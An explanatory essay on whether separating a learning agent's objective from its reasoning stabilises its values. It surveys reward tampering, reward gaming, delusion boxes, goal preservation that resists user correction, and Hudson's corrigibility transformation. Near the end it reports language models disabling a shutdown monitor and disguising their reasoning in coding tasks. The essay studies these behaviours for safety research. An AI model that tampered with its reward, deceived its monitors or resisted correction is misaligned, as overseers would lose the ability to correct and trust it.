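# Does Keeping an Agent's Objective Separate from Its Reasoning Make Its Values More Stable?

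## What it means to separate an objective from reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The rule or device that produces the reward is the reward function. Architectural separation means placing the reward function in a part of the system that the agent's learning and planning do not modify.

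The idea recurs in different forms. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes a layer that governs objectives and sits above the part of an AI system that does the optimizing. Other designs hard-wire a cost module that training never alters, and animals have something similar in the brain circuits behind hunger and thirst. The hope in many such designs is that an agent that cannot rewrite its goal will keep it, so its values will stay stable as its abilities grow.

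An agent that cannot edit its goal can still cheat or develop values its designers did not intend. Similarly, a pupil who cannot change the marking scheme can still copy from a neighbour, or leave school caring only about marks.

### The parts of a learning agent

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, divide a learning system into a policy, a reward signal, a value function and, in some systems, a model of the environment. An example from the third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, shows what each part does. In it, a robot roams an office collecting empty soda cans. The reward signal gives the robot +1 for each can, and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, such as searching, waiting or going back to the charger. The model is what the robot has learned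 about where actions lead, for instance that searching on a low battery may end in a rescue. The value function estimates how much total reward the robot can expect from a given situation onward. An empty corridor that leads to a meeting room littered with cans therefore has a high value, even though the robot earns no reward in the corridor itself.

In this scheme, values are predictions of reward, so without reward there would be no values. But the agent chooses its actions based on value. Sutton and Barto write that we seek states of "highest value, not highest reward" because those states bring the most reward in the long run.

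Confusing means with ends can make an agent pursue the wrong thing. The textbook chapter advises rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that also earns reward for captures might find a way to take pieces and lose the game. The same confusion can arise when a system learns its reward function from human judgements, since people often prefer a situation for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a small constructed example, that a reward function learned from such judgements can produce a policy that scores −1 on the true reward, and that even a slight mixing of means and ends can be enough. Keeping a reward function learned in this way separate from the agent's reasoning would preserve the mistake.

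Many agents divide the learned part in two. The actor holds the policy and chooses actions. The critic holds the value function and predicts reward. One cycle of learning goes like this. The agent is in situation s, the actor picks an action, the world moves to a new situation s′, and the reward function returns a number r. The critic then works out how far its earlier prediction was off:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

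V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates for the old and new situations, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The result δ is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the robot picks up one can, so r = 1, with γ = 0.9, V(s′) = 3 and V(s) = 2. Then δ = 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7, so the outcome was 1.7 better than the critic had predicted. The critic then moves V(s) a fraction of the way toward the improved estimate of 3.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, V(s) goes from 2 to 2.17. The actor also receives the 1.7, which makes it more likely to repeat the action in that situation.

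The reward function contributed 1 of the 1.7, and the critic's own predictions contributed the other 0.7 (0.9 × 3 − 2). So a protected reward function supplies only one term of the training signal, and the critic, which is learned, supplies the rest. In Sutton and Barto's actor-critic network, the actor has no direct access to the reward and receives only δ. If the critic had already estimated V(s) at 3.7, picking up the can would have given δ = 0, and neither the actor nor the critic would have changed, even though the reward was still 1.

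There is a good case that a fixed reward function keeps the critic's values stable, but it depends on a fixed policy, an unchanging environment and a critic that keeps a separate table entry for every situation. Under those conditions, this learning rule provably converges on the correct values, on average, if the learning rate is small enough. The correct value for a corridor depends on the reward function, the robot's policy and where people leave their cans, so it can change when the robot becomes a better searcher or the office moves its kitchen, even if the reward function stays the same. And no agent that deals with a large world can keep a table of every situation in it.

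### A boundary on paper

By convention, reinforcement learning treats the reward computation as outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns to the environment anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, including a robot's motors and sensors or an animal's muscles. Reward also belongs to the environment, even when it is computed inside the agent's body, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may still know exactly how its reward is computed, since the boundary marks the limit of its absolute control, not of its knowledge.

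The location of the boundary also depends on the modeller's purpose. In one of the chapter's exercises, the reader considers whether to draw it for a driver at the pedals and steering wheel, where the tyres meet the road, where the brain meets the body, or at the choice of destination. One robot may also contain several agents, each with its own boundary, and one agent's decisions then form part of the situation another faces.

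The "must" in the textbook's rule is part of a definition of what a modeller should count as environment. It doesn't protect the reward computation from the agent. If anything, the convention should worry a designer, because it places the reward computation in the environment, which the agent acts on. An agent that lacks absolute control over its reward computation may still have plenty of influence over it.

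Standard formulations assume that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption. Real agents, however, share a physical world with the mechanism that delivers their feedback. To study the consequences, the team at DeepMind built a simulated 3D world with no reward channel. Instead, two blocks store the current reward as the difference between their positions along one axis, and the agent can bump into them like any other object. The program that sets the reward moves one block, the offset block, to a position measured from where the other, the base block, originally stood. But the reward is read from where both blocks stand now. Pushing the offset block therefore corrupts the reward only temporarily, while pushing the base block corrupts it permanently. In both cases, the rule that computes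 the reward is intact, but the path from that rule to the learner is not.

The theory of ideal agents makes the same assumption in a purer form. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement learner, a "Cartesian dualist". AIXI acts on the world from outside, and nothing that happens in the world can overwrite its policy. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who controls the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. They contrast this player with an agent that is inside the world it is trying to change and made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes a clean split between agent and world as the typical assumption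 for a single learning agent.

A real barrier is still possible. Engineers can run the reward program on another machine, restrict who may write to it and log every change. How well these measures protect the program depends on the machine, the network and the people with passwords, which the formalism does not model.

### Changing, informing and using the objective

The term "separate objective" conflates three questions: who can change the objective, what information it takes as input, and how the learner uses its output. A design can do well on one and badly on the others.

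Even when an objective is separate from the reasoning, the agent may be able to change it. Designers often train reward functions on human feedback because good ones are hard to write by hand, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that can influence the feedback can then alter the function without touching its code. One remedy, current-reward optimization, has the agent judge possible futures by the reward function it has now. Designs also differ in whether anyone else may change the objective. Chang complains that present systems have no mechanism for questioning whether they should pursue an objective at all, and wants the governing layer to be corrigible, or open to correction. Chang's layer is thus meant to allow revision, while a hard-wired cost module is meant to prevent it. Both separate the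 objective from the optimizer, but an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

A reward function that nobody can change still depends on outside information, which the agent may be able to influence. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. If the assistant gets the user addicted to games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and therefore to satisfy, so the ratings go up. The assistant has changed the user, while the rating form and the rule that turns ratings into reward have stayed the same.

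It also matters how the learner uses the objective's output. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, describes a kind of agent whose world model, value function and reward function are separate items in the source code. This agent cannot ask the reward function to score a hypothetical plan, so it has to carry the plan out or rely on its own learned estimate. Byrnes likens the learning rule to a little demon that edits the agent's desires without understanding them or the world. If the agent had 10 points of desire for an outcome that brings a reward of −5, the demon adjusts the desires to narrow the gap, using rules of thumb such as changing the appeal of whatever the agent happens to be thinking about. On this account, the agent generally ends up pursuing something other than the reward signal.

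Other designs let the planner run the reward function on predicted futures. The protected function then influences the choice of plan, but its score depends on how accurately the world model predicts those futures.

### What may stay stable

The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The intended reward is the number it would receive if reward tracked what the designer wanted. Everitt and colleagues write the observed reward at time t as R(Sₜ; Θₜ) and the intended reward as R(Sₜ; Θ\*), where Sₜ is the state of the world, Θₜ represents the reward function the agent is running, and Θ\* represents the one the designer had in mind. Perfectly protecting the reward function keeps Θₜ constant, so it also preserves any initial difference between Θₜ and Θ\*.

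A claim that separation makes an agent "more stable" could therefore mean that its implemented objective (Θₜ) stays the same, that its learned values stay the same (it goes on seeking and avoiding the same things), or that its behaviour still serves the intended goal. The example of the can-collecting robot, with an invented accident, shows how the implemented objective can stay the same while the learned values and the behaviour go wrong.

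Suppose the designer wants a tidy office. The reward program gives +1 for every can that lands in the robot's bin, and it runs on a chip that the robot cannot write to. The robot backs into a recycling box, spills twelve cans and puts them all in its bin. If we treat this as a single step with r = 12, and the critic's estimate is 2 both before and after, then δ = 12 + 1.8 − 2 = 11.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimated value of standing next to a recycling box rises from 2 to 3.18. The actor receives the same 11.8, so backing into boxes becomes more likely. After enough repetitions, the robot may keep tipping out recycling and collecting it again.

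The program on the chip has not changed, but the robot has come to value recycling boxes, and the office is less tidy than it would be with no robot. The robot did not tamper with anything, since the cans were real and the count was right. Everitt and colleagues class such cases as gaming a reward function, and distinguish them from tampering with the process that produces reward.

An agent's learned values can also change without making its behaviour less useful. The robot might come to value the kitchen because it finds cans there, and the designer would have no complaint. Behaviour can also become harmful when the values stay the same but the environment changes. Sutton and Barto observe that people cannot directly assess the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution gave them a reward signal that makes them seek certain tastes, which may do harm in surroundings unlike the ancestral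 ones. They do not treat this mismatch as a design error. An agent with limited time, senses or computing power sometimes gets closer to its designer's goal by learning to pursue a different one.

The obvious fix is to stop rewarding the robot for cans that came out of a recycling box. To do that, someone would have to rewrite the program on the chip.

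## When an agent gains by changing its own reward function

If a designer can rewrite the program that computes reward, the agent may be able to rewrite it too, or to influence the people who do. Everitt and colleagues call this reward-function tampering. A designer hopes that the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually, if certain conditions hold. These usually include the agent not modifying the source code and not interfering with the feedback that trains the function. Under their definition, the agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

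In one of their invented examples, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to design its own update that always gives the maximum reward. Another example is based on a real bug in some versions of a Super Mario game, which lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

Under this definition, we can identify tampering only after specifying which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which ways of influencing it are legitimate. A description of the environment and the agent's actions is not enough on its own.

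### A grid with two rocks and a diamond

Everitt and colleagues work through the problem in a gridworld, a toy environment made of square tiles. The agent pushes objects around by walking into them. The grid holds one diamond, two rocks and a goal area, and at each step the agent receives

Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The two Θs are the parameters of the reward function, and each is either +1 or −1. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The function starts with these values reversed, giving +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds.

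A user occupies one tile on the grid and resets both parameters to their intended values when the agent steps there. Two other tiles are switches, and each flips one parameter when the agent stands on it. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting position, which has a wall on one side, so the short way to the rocks crosses that tile. The designer assumes that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the switches.

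To find out what the agent stands to gain, Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the agent's actions to the things they affect and on to the reward. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. In the diagram, two kinds of path lead from the first action to the next reward:

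A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The upper path runs through the state of the world, here the positions of the rocks and the diamond. The lower path runs through the parameters of the reward function. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, the team's plain-language post on the work, describes the upper path as the way we want the agent to get reward and the lower path as tampering.

Claim 1 of the paper is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The word "may" is needed because an arrow in the diagram shows only that one thing can affect another. If there is no path, there is no instrumental goal, but a path doesn't prove that there is one. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state has nothing to gain from tampering with it.

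In the grid, a standard agent gains the most by setting both parameters to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area. It then receives 1 + 2 = 3 at every step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

### Judging the future by the present objective

At time k, the standard agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed from t = k + 1 to the last step m

Each future state gets its score from the reward function that will be running at that point. Current-reward optimization changes one subscript:

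Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over the same steps

The agent now scores every future state with the reward function it has when it chooses. Under the standard agent's scoring, switching the diamond parameter to +1 and pushing everything in yields 3 per step. An agent that judges by its present function, which still gives −1 for diamonds, scores the same plan at −1 + 2 = 1. Both agents score leaving the switches alone and pushing in the two rocks at 2. So the standard agent goes to the switch and the other does not, although both could reach it equally easily.

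Everitt and colleagues think that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of an agent gaining by changing its own reward function, while designing an agent that can change any part of its own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that searches for proofs about itself. Its starting code contains axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the program itself and its utility function, which is the measure of success it is built to maximize. The program rewrites its code only after proving that the change yields more utility than leaving the code as it is. It can even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one.

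This rule doesn't make the old function sensible. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of future reward inputs. He notes that in some "uninteresting environments" an agent maximizes reward by repeating the same pleasure-giving action forever, as fast as possible. A Gödel machine might then delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, and still be acting fully in line with its original objective.

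In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent he called an observation-utility maximizer. A reinforcement learner tries to predict its reward signal, whereas Dewey's agent predicts what it will observe and applies its own utility function to the prediction. Demski and Garrabrant find the contrast striking when it comes to wireheading, in which an agent drives up its own reward signal directly. They write that "the problem vanishes" with an observation-utility agent, whereas an advanced reinforcement learner works against each attempt to stop it from wireheading.

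In the same year, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents whose code can change. Their companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considers environments that can read and write the agent's program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways a self-modifying agent could value its plans. In its model, every action includes choosing the agent's utility function for the next step.

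| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future (the result is the same) | Favours it | Comes to care only about surviving |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The one it has now | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The one it will have after the change | Avoids it, unless harmless | Resists correction |

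Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards between 0 and 1. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent expects the command to give it a utility of 1 at every step forever, which comes to the highest possible discounted total, 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ = 0.9. Its moves on the board no longer matter. A realistic agent foresees that its future self would have no reason to win. It evaluates that future by its current chess objective, so it does not submit the command.

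The main theorem of the 2016 paper generalizes the example. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. The agent can still change itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster. Bill Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that such an agent won't modify its utility function, but he assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues dropped that assumption, so their result holds even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

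In this model, the agent can overwrite its utility function with a single action at any time, which is a deliberate overestimate of its power to do so. The function is safe because the agent uses it to judge the results of overwriting it. A hedonistic agent, by contrast, would gain by breaking into a locked server that held its utility function. Everitt and colleagues similarly do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. The protection therefore depends much more on which objective the agent uses to evaluate the future than on where the designer stores that objective.

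Storage still matters for other reasons. An agent with no motive to edit its objective can corrupt it by mistake, which the theorem doesn't cover because it assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. A locked server also keeps other people from editing the objective. An agent that cannot query its reward function, like the one Byrnes describes, cannot use current-reward optimization. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program so that it reports wins, since the utility function would stay the same while its input became false.

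### Preserving the wrong objective

An agent that always judges by its present reward function may act against its earlier choices when that function changes. For example, it could spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, receive an update, and then push them out again to make room for a diamond. This is called time-inconsistency (TI), and Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that handle it differently. A TI-considering agent plans for the effect that a changed reward function will have on its later actions. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will use its present function for all its later choices, even if that function changes. The names "change-anticipating" and "change-ignoring" are easier to remember.

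The difference shows up in the reward per step that each agent expects in the grid, leaving aside the steps it spends walking:

| Plan | Change-anticipating agent | Change-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and the switches | 2 | 2 |
| Switch the diamond parameter to +1 | 1 | 2 |
| Go through the user | −1 | 2 |

Both agents start with the function that rewards rocks, and both use it to score every plan. The change-anticipating agent foresees that if it meets the user, it will then push in the diamond, which its present function scores at −1. So it walks around the user and pushes in the rocks. The change-ignoring agent expects to push in the rocks whatever it does first, so it takes the shortest route, which leads through the user. The user corrects its reward function, and the agent then pushes in the diamond.

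The change-anticipating agent behaves as Steve Omohundro's argument about goal preservation predicts. Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any capable system will try to keep its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. A page on his site, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot that resists being modified to also play checkers, because it would then play less chess.

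The page also lists exceptions. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals, and a defeated military system would rather accept changes that keep some of its original goals than be completely destroyed. In these cases too, the system judges the bargain by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues add that the drive works only if the agent can foresee the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its present utility function.

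Claim 2 puts the argument in causal terms. For a change-anticipating agent, the path from action to reward that passes through the reward function also passes through the agent's own later choices:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The agent can therefore gain by influencing its future reward function only because that function will guide its future actions. Under the three assumptions set out below, the only instrumental goal it can have for the function is to preserve it. Claim 3, which needs only two of these assumptions, is that a change-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function at all.

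The change-anticipating agent would give a designer a stable objective, but the wrong one. With two rocks in the goal area, the observed reward is 2 per step and the intended reward is −2. The standard agent flips the switch but delivers the diamond along with the rocks, so it scores −1 on the intended function. Preserving the objective can therefore do more harm than corrupting it. Walking around the user also counts as tampering under the paper's definition, because the designer was relying on the agent not to do it.

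The same motive can stop an agent from learning. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that if a designer intends a realistic agent's utility function to improve as the agent learns about human values, the agent will want to make itself stop learning. Similarly, it may remove its tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

The change-ignoring agent does better in the grid partly because of the layout. It meets the user only because the user stands along its route. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep pushing rocks. The agent also has no reason to guard its reward function against accidents. The ignorant agent in the 2016 paper plans in the same way, and that paper describes its indifference as a fault that could lead it to damage its own circuits. Five years later, indifference had become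 a way to let users correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the designs depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

Designers may make this choice without noticing when they choose a learning rule. Two common rules, SARSA and Q-learning, estimate the value of each action. SARSA updates its estimate using the action the agent takes next, while Q-learning uses the next action it currently estimates to be best, even if the agent will take a different one. If an update to the reward function will change the agent's later actions, SARSA's estimates can reflect this, but Q-learning's cannot. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA may naturally be change-anticipating and Q-learning change-ignoring.

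### Three assumptions that can fail

The first assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption fails if others can inspect the function. An agent that wants to make a deal might rewrite its reward function to convince the other side that it will cooperate. Like Omohundro's bankrupt system, it would be changing its objective because the change serves its current one.

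The function must also be uninformative, meaning that the agent can learn nothing from it about how the world will change. Suppose a user responds to every odd setting of the reward function in a way that reveals something useful, such as where the diamonds are. A change-anticipating agent could gain by altering the function just to watch the user's reaction. The function need not be uninformative for a change-ignoring agent that plans as though it will never see its future reward functions.

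Finally, the function must be state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world but not what the reward function itself will be at that time. A well-meaning designer can easily break this assumption. For example, a designer who worries that an agent will resist updates might add a bonus for each update it accepts, which gives the agent a reason to provoke updates. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tested this in a small fruit-picking grid where an agent receives an update if it picks unripe fruit under supervision. Agents with a large bonus for updates often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went to find supervised fruit.

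Everitt and colleagues concede that many real settings will not fully satisfy these assumptions, but they think listing them is useful because a designer can then check each case. This is a modest use for a theorem, but the bonus for updates shows why it helps. That proposal sounds safe if no one checks what the reward depends on.

### Learning the intended reward function

Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that, unlike the previous two, give the agent a reason to find out what its designer wants. Both are built so that the agent cannot steer the outcome of its learning.

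In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent starts with a probability for each function the designer might have in mind, and a model of what feedback the user would give in each case. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as feedback comes in. It scores the result of each plan using the beliefs it would hold after the feedback that plan would produce. Dewey's proposed value-learning agent also evaluates plans using future beliefs. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that it weighs each possible future by the probabilities over utility functions "that would hold if that future came to pass".

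Suppose the agent in the grid thinks it equally likely that the designer wants only diamonds or only rocks. If it acts without asking, any set of objects it pushes in has an expected intended reward of 0, because the two possibilities cancel out. If it visits the user first, it will get 1 per step if the answer is diamonds and 2 if the answer is rocks, for an average of 1.5. So it goes to the user as soon as possible, even if the user is out of its way. Everitt and colleagues warn programmers against the tempting shortcut of planning with the best guess so far, because that would produce a change-ignoring agent, which has no reason to ask.

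Here is how the four agents end up, assuming that all the objects each one wants fit in the goal area:

| Agent | What it does | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and pushes in everything | 3 | −1 |
| Change-anticipating | Avoids the user and pushes in both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Change-ignoring | Passes the user on its way and pushes in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
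| Direct-learning | Goes to the user to learn the task, then pushes in the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The direct-learning agent's 1 in the observed-reward column is the value the grid's reward function returns after the user resets it. The agent does not try to maximize observed reward.

Claim 4 is that, under adapted versions of the three assumptions, direct learning guarantees that the only instrumental goal the agent can have for the user's feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. That is usually welcome, but it also gives the agent a reason to interrogate the user by force. Demski and Garrabrant raise a related worry about agents that learn what people value, writing that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." Such an agent could be motivated to give people a drug that changes what they want, if that made its job easier.

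The harder problem is modeling the user. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how feedback relates to that reward, and the designer has to specify the relationship in advance. One proposal is to assume that users act roughly rationally, choosing better actions more often than worse ones, but this assumption doesn't hold for feedback the agent has corrupted. If the model is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A direct-learning agent has no reward function to tamper with, but its designer's assumptions about the user serve much the same purpose and can be wrong in the same way.

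The other design, a counterfactual reward function, doesn't require specifying this model. The agent works out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then optimizes that function. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that this policy would lead to a function that rewards diamonds, so it goes after the diamond. It would gain nothing by flipping the switches, because they don't affect what would have happened under the harmless policy.

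Under the three original assumptions, such an agent's only possible instrumental goal for its actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the hypothetical one (Claim 5). The drawback is that the agent may ignore a real update that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

Both methods can take a lot of computation, but an agent that expects its objective to change can plan for several possible objectives at once, which may make it more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this foresight with the change-ignoring agent's indifference by having the agent ignore possible changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could then replace the process with one that always returns the present reward function, and the agent would have no reason to prevent this.

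### Making a goal accept updates

In a paper that first appeared in 2025, Hudson tries to get the same openness to correction for almost any goal. In the paper's opening example, an agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. By default, the agent heads for its target and refuses to shut down. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent takes a detour to press the button. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, it returns to the tile to trigger more requests. The designer could also penalize pressing the button, but nobody can list every way of blocking a request in the real world.

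Hudson's solution has two steps. The agent first gets the ability to refuse any update at no cost, as part of each action. Once refusing is free, it would be wasteful to go out of its way to prevent updates. Then Hudson replaces the agent's goal with a new one that pays for each action as if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

reward = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts

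Here Q(s, a, refuse) is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action a in situation s and refused any update. The new goal counts only the reward for the present action (its discount factor is 0), so the agent gains nothing in future steps by preserving the new goal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that under the original goal the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, while the detour to the button is worth 9 either way. The agent takes the direct route and refuses. Under the new goal, with δ = 0.1, the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses and 10.1 if it accepts, and the detour is worth 9 if it refuses and 9.1 if it accepts. The agent now does best by taking the direct route and accepting.

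Hudson proves that this works for every goal that places no value on the goal itself, which is close to Everitt and colleagues' requirement that reward be state-based. The new goal leads the agent to accept updates sent through designated channels and does not reduce its performance before an update arrives. The claim about performance depends on the same action having the same outcome whichever goal the agent has, so it could fail if people treat agents differently depending on their goals. In practice, blocking an update must also have at least a small downside for the agent, or the agent will be indifferent to doing it. An agent that accepts correction can still do a lot of damage before anyone asks it to stop.

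The construction does not separate the objective from the agent's reasoning. Nobody can write down Q in a complex setting, so Hudson proposes estimating it with a critic that shares a neural network with the actor. The reward then depends on the agent's own learned predictions rather than on a locked reward module. The construction resists tampering partly because the agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any change the action makes to the goal comes too late to affect that reward.

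In Hudson's first gridworld experiment, agents had to disable an unauthorized source of shutdown requests while leaving the authorized one alone. Agents usually did this when trained with the transformed goal, but almost never when trained with the ordinary goal, with bonuses for updates, or with a rule that forced them to accept updates.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each was given coding tasks that it could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When instructed to pass the tests and informed that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%.

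Hudson changed only the prompt, so these results show that the models can follow a description of such a goal. Whether training would instil one remains untested. The transformation also left the original goal unchanged, and the models still set out to exploit the tests in 92.2% of cases. The monitor caught nearly all of these cases.

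## Misleading a reward function that cannot be edited

Even if nobody, including the agent, can edit a reward function, the function still needs information about the world, and the agent may be able to falsify that information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The unchanged reward function then rewards the car for arriving, although it is still miles away.

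This is input tampering, and some of it already happens. People build virtual reality headsets partly to make their own brains respond to surroundings that aren't there, and artificial sweeteners make the tongue respond as if to sugar. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites several studies of software agents that cheated on tasks, for instance by falsifying intermediate metrics.

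### Fake diamonds

A reward function pays out on the assumption that its input has a certain relationship to the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in this relationship is harmless. If the input comes from the agent's own camera, for instance, the picture changes whenever the agent turns its head. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the agent tampers with the input if it changes the relationship beyond the range the designer intended. They write the input at time t as

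Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

Here Sₜ describes the task-relevant features, such as the positions of the diamonds, and Θᴼₜ describes how those features show up in the observation. Tampering follows a path that bypasses the parameters of the reward function:

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

Claim 6 of their paper is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper in this way.

The definition refers to task-relevant features because a definition based on the camera alone would miss obvious cases. An agent that holds a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens hasn't altered the camera, but the picture no longer matches where the diamonds are.

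In a new version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent steps on it, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by stepping on the first tile until fake diamonds fill its view and then walking to the goal area. With two goal tiles in view, it then earns 2 per step without moving any objects, whereas moving the grid's only real diamond to the goal area earns at most 1.

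Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as one variety of gaming. The can-collecting robot that tipped over a recycling box was also gaming its reward function, but its cans were real and its input was accurate. A designer can look for that kind of fault by feeding the function made-up inputs and checking the scores, so protecting the function secures the part of the process that was already easiest to inspect. The route from the world to the input is much harder to test, because the designer would have to arrange the world itself.

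### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that can alter all of an agent's observations before the agent receives them. As part of each action, the agent writes the program that the box runs on those observations. The initial program leaves them unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealized agents modelled on AIXI would use the box to deceive themselves.

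The reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Then:

value of using the box ≥ P

value of not using it ≤ P × r̄ + (1 − P)

The second line favors honest work by assuming that the agent would earn a perfect 1 if there were no box. Even so, using the box is the better choice once P > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that averages 0.5 by honest work will start cheating by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 will start by the time it is about 91% sure. A higher average can delay the cheating, but the threshold stays below 1 as long as honest work earns less than the maximum. *Model-based Utility Functions* adds that exploration can bring P as close to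 1 as necessary.

The goal-seeking agent is the closest match to an agent with a protected reward function, because its goal is a fixed test that it applies to its observations. The value of passing the test halves with each step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten actions, but three fake observations would pass the test. The agent will use the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8%.

A prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility by correctly predicting its next observation, uses the box to produce a predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent resists the box, because it looks for observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and the output of its own program rules out very few. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But it has no particular reason to deliver diamonds or drive anyone home, so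 a designer who wanted either would have to give it another goal.

Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box. The machine requires a proof before any rewrite, but this requirement does not rule out the box, because using it leaves the utility function unchanged and scores well under that function.

An agent with a permanent reward of 1 still has something to lose if the world can alter its code. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau show that the optimal reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its original program. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, and could make one by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

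### Shared and separate sensors

Cheating harms some of these agents more than others. The reinforcement learner overwrites only the reward and still receives accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world or detect approaching danger. This gives them a reason not to cheat, or at least to wait.

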